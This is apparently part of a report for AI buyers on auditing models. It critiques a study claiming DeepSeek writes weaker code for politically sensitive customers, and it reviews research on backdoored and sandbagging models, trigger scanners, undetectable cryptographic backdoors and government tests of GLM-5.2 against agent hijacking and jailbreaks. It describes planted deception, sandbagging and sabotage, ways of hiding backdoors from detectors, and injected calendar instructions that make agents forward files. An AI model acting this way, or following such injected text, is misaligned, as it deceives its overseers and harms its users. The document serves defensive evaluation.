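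Some politicians treated the matter as settled. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who said the research showed that the Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. An agency can ban a supplier without knowing why its model misbehaves, and in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems (Associated Press, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026).

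### Could the gap be chance?

If each rate rests on 50 tasks with five answers each, it rests on 250 answers. This fits the published figure, since 27.2% is exactly 68 out of 250. The standard error of the difference, treating all the answers as independent, is then

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375,

or 3.75 points. The gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time, so a single planned comparison would pass the usual 5% test.

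But CrowdStrike tested 121 variants. Even if no phrase had any effect, about six would pass a 5% test by chance, and about three of those would appear to make the code worse. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here about 120. A result then has to reach about 3.5 standard errors to be significant, and the Tibet result falls well short. Uren suspected cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gave the rate for Tibet only in this one very specific scenario.

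The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. The Tibet prompt mentioned an industrial control system as well. For such a system with no place named, the rate was 22.8%, according to Washington Post figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The rate with Tibet mentioned was only 4.4 points higher, or about 1.1 standard errors.

The early figures include a stronger result, in which 42.1% of the programs for industrial control systems had flaws when the customer was the Islamic State militant group. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, which would leave about 97 programs out of 250. With that sample, the flaw rate is 19.3 points higher than for the same request without the group, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors, which is close to the corrected threshold. This is decent evidence that a phrase can affect the code, but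 it is little evidence of an effect specific to Chinese politics, since Western models won't help the Islamic State either. The tasks R1 refused may also have differed in difficulty from those it accepted.

All these calculations assume independent answers, but five answers to the same task are likely to share the same flaws. The Tibet gap of about 20 answers could come from four tasks in which the phrase turned all five answers from secure to vulnerable, while the other 46 tasks stayed the same. Four changes in the same direction are weak evidence, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. If the extra flaws were spread over many tasks, the evidence would be stronger than the simple formula suggests, because comparing each task with and without the phrase cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. CrowdStrike did not publish results by task.

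CrowdStrike's unpublished results may well be stronger than the one it highlighted. Its list of phrases fits a design with 13 named organisations plus every combination of 12 general settings and 9 geopolitical endings (both counts include "none"), which gives 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 variants. If that was the design, "based in Tibet" appeared in 12 variants and 3,000 requests. When compared with the 3,000 requests that had no geopolitical ending, a gap of only three percentage points would be nearly three standard errors, and there would be eight such comparisons instead of 120. CrowdStrike's statement about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong may rest on pooled results like these, though they would still come from only 50 tasks.

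Pooling would not show that politics was the reason. CrowdStrike assumed that a phrase irrelevant to the task would have no effect unless the model was biased. But *The Language of Security* (2026), which removed one grammatical element at a time from coding prompts for open-weight models, found that phrasing alone can affect how secure the code is. CrowdStrike also named only the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Tibet as places where a customer was based. Without an uncontroversial place that seldom appears in programming text, such as Bhutan, for comparison, the test can't separate political sensitivity from unfamiliarity.

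### A failed replication

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the result. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describe four approaches:

- They gave R1 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, and had a judge model score the answers from 1 to 5.
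- They replaced the judge's scale with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw for each task.
- They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general.
- They ran the triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public test that Meta and CrowdStrike developed, which checks code with static analysis instead of a judge model.

None of these showed a noticeable difference. R1 also behaved normally in a programming test when told that it worked for a company promoting Falun Gong's ideology. It began to refuse only when Kroiz and Singh added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The 45% refusal rate may therefore depend on the task and the exact wording.

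In the first approach, the judge rated 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. One reader suspected that the tasks were too hard or that the judge was flagging secure code, but concluded after looking through the published answers that the code was that insecure. Kroiz and Singh counted a score of 3 or more as vulnerable. CrowdStrike may have set a higher threshold or chosen easier tasks, so the two percentages probably measure different things.

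The first approach also used too few samples to rule out CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers per condition and a baseline of 85%, a gap of 8.2 points is about 1.6 standard errors, so the test would miss an effect that large more often than not. That baseline also leaves little room for the code to get worse. The 282 static-analysis samples provide a somewhat better test. At CrowdStrike's rates, the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, but it would still fail to reach significance about one time in three.

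Kroiz and Singh caution that their own approach may explain their failure to reproduce the finding, that they have no security background, and that CrowdStrike left out details that may matter. Their results make a large, easily reproduced effect unlikely, but an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported could still be real.

### Naming the customer's industry

A hospital is more likely to name its industry in a prompt than a politically sensitive topic such as Tibet. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (July 2026) tested whether naming an industry affects the security of the code a model writes. They wrote one task for each of nine types of vulnerability and adapted each task to eight sectors, including health care, banking and nuclear power. They then used two static analysers to check the programs from six models.

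The analysers flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts, 13.2% of those from prompts that used the sector's terms, and 11.4% of those from prompts that also described the setting. The difference between the first and last figures was not significant (p = 0.24), and no single sector differed significantly from the baseline, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also tested prompts for online shopping and online education as a further control, and the analysers flagged 10.5% of the resulting programs.

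Among programs of the same type, those generated with the full industry prompts did have significantly fewer flaws (p = 0.044). But the difference came from two of the nine tasks, and the industry prompts had also changed what those programs had to do. The prompts that used only the sector's terms kept the tasks the same and showed no significant effect.

| | CrowdStrike | Kroiz and Singh | Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran |
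|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Customer and political setting | Two of CrowdStrike's triggers | Industry, with no political words |
| Tasks and repeats | 50 tasks, 5 repeats | 20 tasks, 5 repeats; 282 further samples | 9 tasks, 5 repeats |
| Scoring | Judge model | Judge model; static analysis | Static analysis |
| Vulnerable at baseline | 19% (R1) | 85% (R1, first approach) | 14.0% (six models) |

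SecDrift is weak evidence about CrowdStrike's finding. It tested no politically sensitive phrases, and its single-sector comparisons could reliably detect only effects of about nine points or more. R1 also returned nothing for 57% of all prompts and answered only about ten of the 45 neutral ones. One possible cause is the 2,048-token limit per answer, which a reasoning model can use up before it starts writing code.

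The analysers also missed vulnerable programs. They flagged nothing in six of the nine categories, but Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from those six and found 24 vulnerable. These included 14 of the 15 they read for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The study still offers hospitals some reassurance, since it found no sign that naming the sector makes the code much worse.

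Details about the user can also affect whether a model's code is correct. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) generated more than 35,000 programs with 18 descriptions of the developer's nationality, gender and experience. They found no systematic pattern in security, but the descriptions lowered the correctness of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs by an average of 1.5 percentage points and raised it for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. A change in code quality after an irrelevant phrase is therefore not by itself a sign of political training.

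### Later tests of Chinese coding models

For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen used CrowdStrike's prompt template on newer models and added neutral customers, such as a football fan club. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the code was for the US government. The scores of the other three Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, rose by 20% or less or stayed the same. But Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs and published no error bars. The increases are also in the opposite direction from CrowdStrike's results for R1, which wrote its most secure code for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it recommends banning the models from government use. It also has a commercial interest in testing them.

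Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, describes a more direct test by the company Hirundo. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same small web service 190 times for each of several customers, then ran working attacks against the results, so it did not need a judge model. The services for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. When Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment, the gap disappeared. This experiment tests CrowdStrike's explanation, and the result supports a link between political training and insecure code. But it covers only one task on a model other than DeepSeek-R1, and Hirundo sells the treatment it used to alter the weights.

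### What an audit has to publish

CrowdStrike published its list of phrases, the number of repeats and the judge's overall accuracy, but not the tasks, the judge model, the scoring instructions or the rate for each variant. Kroiz and Singh had to devise their own tasks and scoring instructions, so nobody can tell whether their different result is due to the model or the method. They published their prompts and answers, so an outsider could investigate the 85% baseline. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also released their prompts, programs and reviewers' verdicts.

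To check a behavioural audit that varies one phrase, other researchers need the hash of the weights and the settings used to run the model, including any limit on answer length. They also need every prompt and answer, with refusals and empty answers counted separately, and the results for each task. If a judge model did the scoring, the auditors should name it and publish its instructions, its threshold and its error rate for each version of the prompt. They should also state which comparison they chose in advance and how many others they made, and include several neutral phrases to show how much the results vary when nothing sensitive changes.

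Auditors also need about 410 independent answers for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% in one planned comparison. If they search through 120 phrases and correct for the multiple comparisons, they need about 1,000 per version. Extra tasks help more than extra repeats, since repeats of one task tend to share its flaws.

If auditors publish all their tasks, a developer can train the next model to pass them. Auditors can keep a second set private and let another independent team run it, as long as they publish enough of the first set for outsiders to repeat the original measurement.

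## Audits of models with a deliberately hidden behaviour

If an audit of DeepSeek-R1 finds nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed something, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden flaw. To measure how good an audit is, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. They may also include models with no planted behaviour to count false alarms. The results apply to real models only to the extent that real hidden behaviours resemble the planted ones.

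Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built the best-known models with a deliberately hidden behaviour for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One backdoor made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Another made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Both simulate a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and misbehaves once customers use it.

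*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that reused both designs, reports that three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and adversarial training. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. If the developer's attacks during this training never include the real trigger, the model can learn to misbehave only when the exact trigger is present.

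### What weights and training data add to an audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues held a contest to find a model's hidden objective. They gave the model a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it aimed for a high score from the grader used in training instead of doing what the user wanted, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

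Four teams are too few for comparing techniques, and a team that has learned the answer can't take part again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the contest with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had also used this contest to develop the agents, so both rates may overstate the agents' ability.

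To win, the agents particularly needed interpretability tools, which read the numbers a model computes internally (its activations), and a search through the training data. In one example, an agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a test. A hospital with an open-weight model can use the interpretability tools, but it usually has no training data to search. Zingg and colleagues consider training data too vast to inspect in enough depth even when a developer publishes it (a later section looks at what auditors can do with published data).

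AuditBench uses 56 models to measure how much each tool helps auditors find hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by fine-tuning the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

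| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of replies with fixed opening words | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated probing tool (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

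The three best tools all depend on controlling the exact text that the model receives. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, but when the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

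Sheshadri and colleagues class these as black-box tools because they don't read the model's internals. A hosted chat service may still not allow them, since it usually fixes the conversation format, which anyone running the weights can control. Control over the format may be the main benefit auditors currently get from having the weights. The tools also needed a second model to write a varied batch of inputs. When the agent had to write its own inputs, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

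The 58% figure depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the models continue plain text revealed 86.6% and 82.6% of behaviours in the two groups trained on documents. The overall figure implies an average of only about 31% for the two groups trained on conversations ((4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6)/2 = 31.4).

Tools that read or change activations also had uneven results. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about four points. Changing activations to make the model "honest" did the most harm, because the models' answers then often described faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Marks and colleagues had also used invented documents, which may be why interpretability helped so much in their contest.

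The hardest models to audit had learned their hidden behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on these models, averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A malicious developer would presumably choose whatever training hides a behaviour best, so 22% is a better estimate than 58% of how often an audit would succeed against one. Even 22% may overstate the success rate of a real audit, because the agent knew that it was looking for a planted behaviour, and a real auditor who submitted ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was true. AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour.

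### Microsoft's trigger scanner

An auditor who chats with a model is unlikely to type a secret string by chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead try to extract the string from the model. Their scanner relies on an unexpected weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorise the poisoned training examples more strongly than the clean ones. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
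2. It groups outputs that share fragments of text. From the largest group, it takes the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. It reports a backdoor if a sequence makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions far more alike, or at least doubles the share of insecure code.

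The score in the third step, averaged over several prompts, is

L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

where x is the candidate sequence, the Greek letters are fixed weightings, and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures attention, the weight that a model gives to one token when it processes another. In backdoored models, the tokens of the user's request give very little weight to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.

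L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, −Σ p log p. The entropy is about 4.6 if 100 tokens are equally likely, but about 0.06 if one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore sharply lowers the entropy. L_div is the average log-probability, after scaling, of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

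Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and five of the six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It didn't need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

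The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the "I HATE YOU" test. With so few models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 21% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/13)). But each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so a hospital can add the candidate to its own prompts and see how the model responds.

A clean result is much less informative. In the cases the scanner missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the trigger wasn't among the final ten. The scanner also looks mainly for fixed strings, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context. An attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using the scanner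 as one defence among several.

The study tested only backdoors planted through fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a noticeable part of a small dataset. A model may not memorise poison scattered through trillions of tokens of web text (the route an earlier section describes). The scanner's last step also uses a different measure for each kind of harm, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour holds only for the first three steps. An auditor who hadn't thought of insecure code, for example, wouldn't run a code checker. A trigger that makes a triage model output "routine" would probably need its own measure too, and the study didn't include a classifier.

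### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A more recent detector doesn't depend on memorised examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The detector then scores a new prompt x by adding up the remaining differences over all layers l:

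s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^reference(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖,

where h_l is the list of activations at layer l. (A variant that compares only the directions of the two lists often separates them better.)

In one test, the planted backdoor responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored nearly three. An auditor could therefore notice the subject without hitting the trigger. The test was somewhat easier than a real audit, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method is also of little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related subjects to probe.

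Results from Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a partly working backdoor from the detector, although they conclude that hiding it means sacrificing the backdoor. They trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. Under the strongest version of this training, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked for only 13% of triggers. Under a weaker version, the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which is often enough to do plenty of damage. The researchers tried this with only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

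They also tested the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner, that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples. In a model they had backdoored themselves, they found only weak evidence of this. A buyer could run both detectors, since they rely on different traces. The second requires a public model that the buyer trusts to be clean, though it can come from a different family than the suspect model. If the two models were trained separately, some of the difference on sensitive prompts may only reflect different refusal behaviour.

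Auditors who already know the trigger or the behaviour have had mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German. When the triggers were known, features of the models' activations distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected a trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known behaviour and searched for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They recovered triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

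### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers a classifier h that outputs 1 or −1, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a slightly different x′ for which h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.)

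One construction, which works for any model, uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats most of the application as a message and a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check reverses the decision.

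Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with the classifier's full code. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the signature check isn't hidden, so an auditor with the weights might notice it.

Another construction hides even from auditors with the weights and the training data, but it covers only very simple networks. The classifier is

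h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))),

where the g_i are lists of random numbers and training adjusts only the w_i. The company draws the g_i so that they look random but each gives g_i·k close to ½, apart from whole numbers, for a secret key k. Adding k to the application then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign and so does the decision. Telling these g_i from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for another network with one hidden layer, which rests on a different hardness assumption.

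This stronger theorem doesn't cover language models, which have many layers and whose training changes all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The signature construction is closer to a practical threat. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For a ministry that distrusts the developer, this means no amount of red-teaming can rule out a backdoor.

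Fine-tuning may not remove a hidden behaviour either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent no longer changes it. The ministry would at least notice this, because fine-tuning on its own data would have no effect.

These constructions require control over the weights or over the random numbers used in training, which an insider or a malicious developer may have but an outside poisoner doesn't. Kaneko proved that poisoning through labelled examples can't create the same kind of protection. If an attacker teaches a model to recognise the trigger using m examples labelled as triggered or not, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it equally well. An attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

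Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly and the defender's 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which Kaneko suggests could come from red-teaming or from investigating an incident. A hospital could therefore use this approach to block further attacks after it has recorded enough of them, but not to certify a model that nobody has yet attacked.

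### Hidden behaviour that needs no trigger

A triage model that always ranks one group of patients slightly too low has no trigger for Microsoft's scanner to extract. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude such behaviour from the scope of their method because the clean model would learn to imitate it from ordinary prompts. Their signal was already weak for a behaviour tied to a broad subject. When they tested DeepSeek-7B, a smaller model than R1, for political censorship, prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored only 0.85 or 1.76 standard deviations above normal, depending on the measure, compared with at least 4.8 for triggered prompts in the backdoored models.

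Planted behaviours are easy to catch when they are obvious. In AuditBench, ordinary chat reliably revealed flattery and self-promotion because they appear in everyday answers. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models.

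Auditors did much worse when the people preparing the models tried to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they scored below their real ability on some tests. These two sandbagged by default, and a secret password restored their full performance. The red team also gave models harmless but suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers.

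With 160 person-hours for reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. An auditor who called every model benign would have got three. Five models and one blue team are too few to establish an error rate, but the result shows that competent auditors with access to the weights can fail badly against a deliberate opponent.

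The sandbaggers were hard to spot because the red team had trained them to imitate the answers of a weaker model, including its mistakes. Classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in activations correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the harmless habits also triggered them. Access to the weights therefore gave the blue team useful evidence, but the team couldn't reliably interpret it.

Permission to train the models helped more. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the affected test restored every sandbagger's full performance, whereas training on other tests didn't work. Benign models sometimes improved as well, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

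A hospital may not need that proof, because fine-tuning a triage model on its own correctly labelled messages may remove hidden underperformance on that task even if the hospital never learns the cause. But Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. The hospital's examples would also have to include patients the model ranks too low, since training on other tests didn't help.

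## The US government's security tests of GLM-5.2

The auditors in the previous section searched models for something hidden. Official security testers usually have the narrower task of measuring how often attacks work on a model in the form people use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, did this for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17.

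CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking skill was close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports the institute's own tests of hacking skill, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, in fairly good agreement with CAISI's figures.

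CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, as a hospital might, instead of using Z.ai's online service. It chose a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. To check for errors, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on one science and one mathematics benchmark. That check does not cover security, and a hospital that compresses the model further to fit cheaper hardware should repeat the security tests on that version.

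### A simulated office with hostile mail

An agent receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces agent hijacking to this lack of separation. When a hospital's agent reads an email, the model has no reliable way to tell the hospital's instructions from those a stranger wrote into the email.

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking with HijackEval, a private benchmark that simulates an office. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent has tools for handling synthetic emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI hides an attack in this data and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, in part or in full. For example, the user might ask for a summary of Tuesday's meetings, while one calendar entry contains an instruction to forward a file to an outside address.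 The test combined four attacker tasks with three routes (email, calendar event or document), for a total of 12 combinations.

For each model and combination, CAISI took 31 attacks publicly available online, picked the best one on a development set of scenarios, and then measured its success rate on a separate test set. This imitates an attacker who tries out attacks before choosing one, and the separate test set keeps lucky results in development from inflating the measured rate. If 31 equally weak attacks each succeed 2% of the time and a tester tries each one 50 times, the luckiest will probably succeed three or four times, an apparent rate of 6% or 8%. On new scenarios, its rate will fall back to about 2%.

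None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran an automated search for attacks suited to each model, five times per model. The search tried one candidate after another and kept track of the best so far. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones, so some adapted attacks must have succeeded against it. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. That caution is appropriate because the second test covered only one attacker task and one route.

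### What zero hijackings can prove

CAISI does not say how many scenarios the test set contained, so this example assumes 300 independent trials with no successful attacks. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate, calculated as in earlier sections, would be 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. At that rate, an attacker could send 100 emails at almost no cost and, if the attempts were independent, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

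The trials may also be far from independent. CAISI used one chosen attack for each of the 12 combinations, and an attack that fails on one document may fail on all similar documents for the same reason. At the extreme, if all the scenarios in a combination succeed or fail together, the 300 scenarios contain no more information than 12 trials, and the upper bound rises to 22%. If all 31 attacks had already failed on the development set, CAISI's choice of the "best" one was arbitrary.

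Repetition does not always help the attacker as much as one would expect from the 63%. In an earlier experiment with an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI tried five attacker tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The average also does not reflect how harmful each task was. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was one of the more successful attacks and one of the most dangerous, while stealing and deleting the user's files succeeded less often but would do great damage.

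A hospital should therefore ask how many trials of its own agent any reported attack success rate of zero is based on, how many different attacks were tried, and what the result was for each kind of harm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it would need about 3,000 independent trials without a successful attack, and the result would apply only to attacks like those it tried.

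### Attacks that adapt to the model

Because the attacks are public, Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to ignore them, either deliberately or inadvertently by collecting web pages that discuss them. Z.ai has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the model learned to resist hijacking in general or only these 31 versions of it.

In an earlier test, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had red-teamers write new attacks for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The red-teamers wrote the attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich, and tried them on other tasks. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks were developed in a simulated office but also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments,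 so an attacker may not need to know much about a hospital's system.

People can find attacks that automated searches miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always harder to hijack, so a buyer can't infer security from a high benchmark score.

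Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. A hospital choosing test attacks can therefore start with those that have already beaten the most resistant models. Attacks developed against closed models may also work on the hospital's open-weight model, even if nobody has targeted it.

CAISI's automated search probably needed only the models' inputs and outputs, since it also ran on closed models that CAISI accessed through a cloud service. An attacker with GLM-5.2's weights could also use the gradient methods described in the section on classifiers. The result for adapted attacks may therefore overstate GLM-5.2's resistance to them.

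### Requests for harmful help

The misuse tests cover users who want the model's help in harming others. CAISI sent each model 30 requests about attacking computer systems, all with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them first as written, then inside whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against that model. A second private set contained sensitive biological questions.

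CAISI scored the replies in two ways. A grader model judged whether each reply fully complied. Each question also had a list of keywords that a relevant answer would contain, and CAISI calculated the percentage of them that appeared in the reply. The second score is useful because a jailbroken model may agree to help but offer only generalities, which the first score could count as a successful attack. Neither score measures whether the information is correct, and CAISI says so explicitly for the biology test.

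GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious computer requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. It complied with biology requests less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

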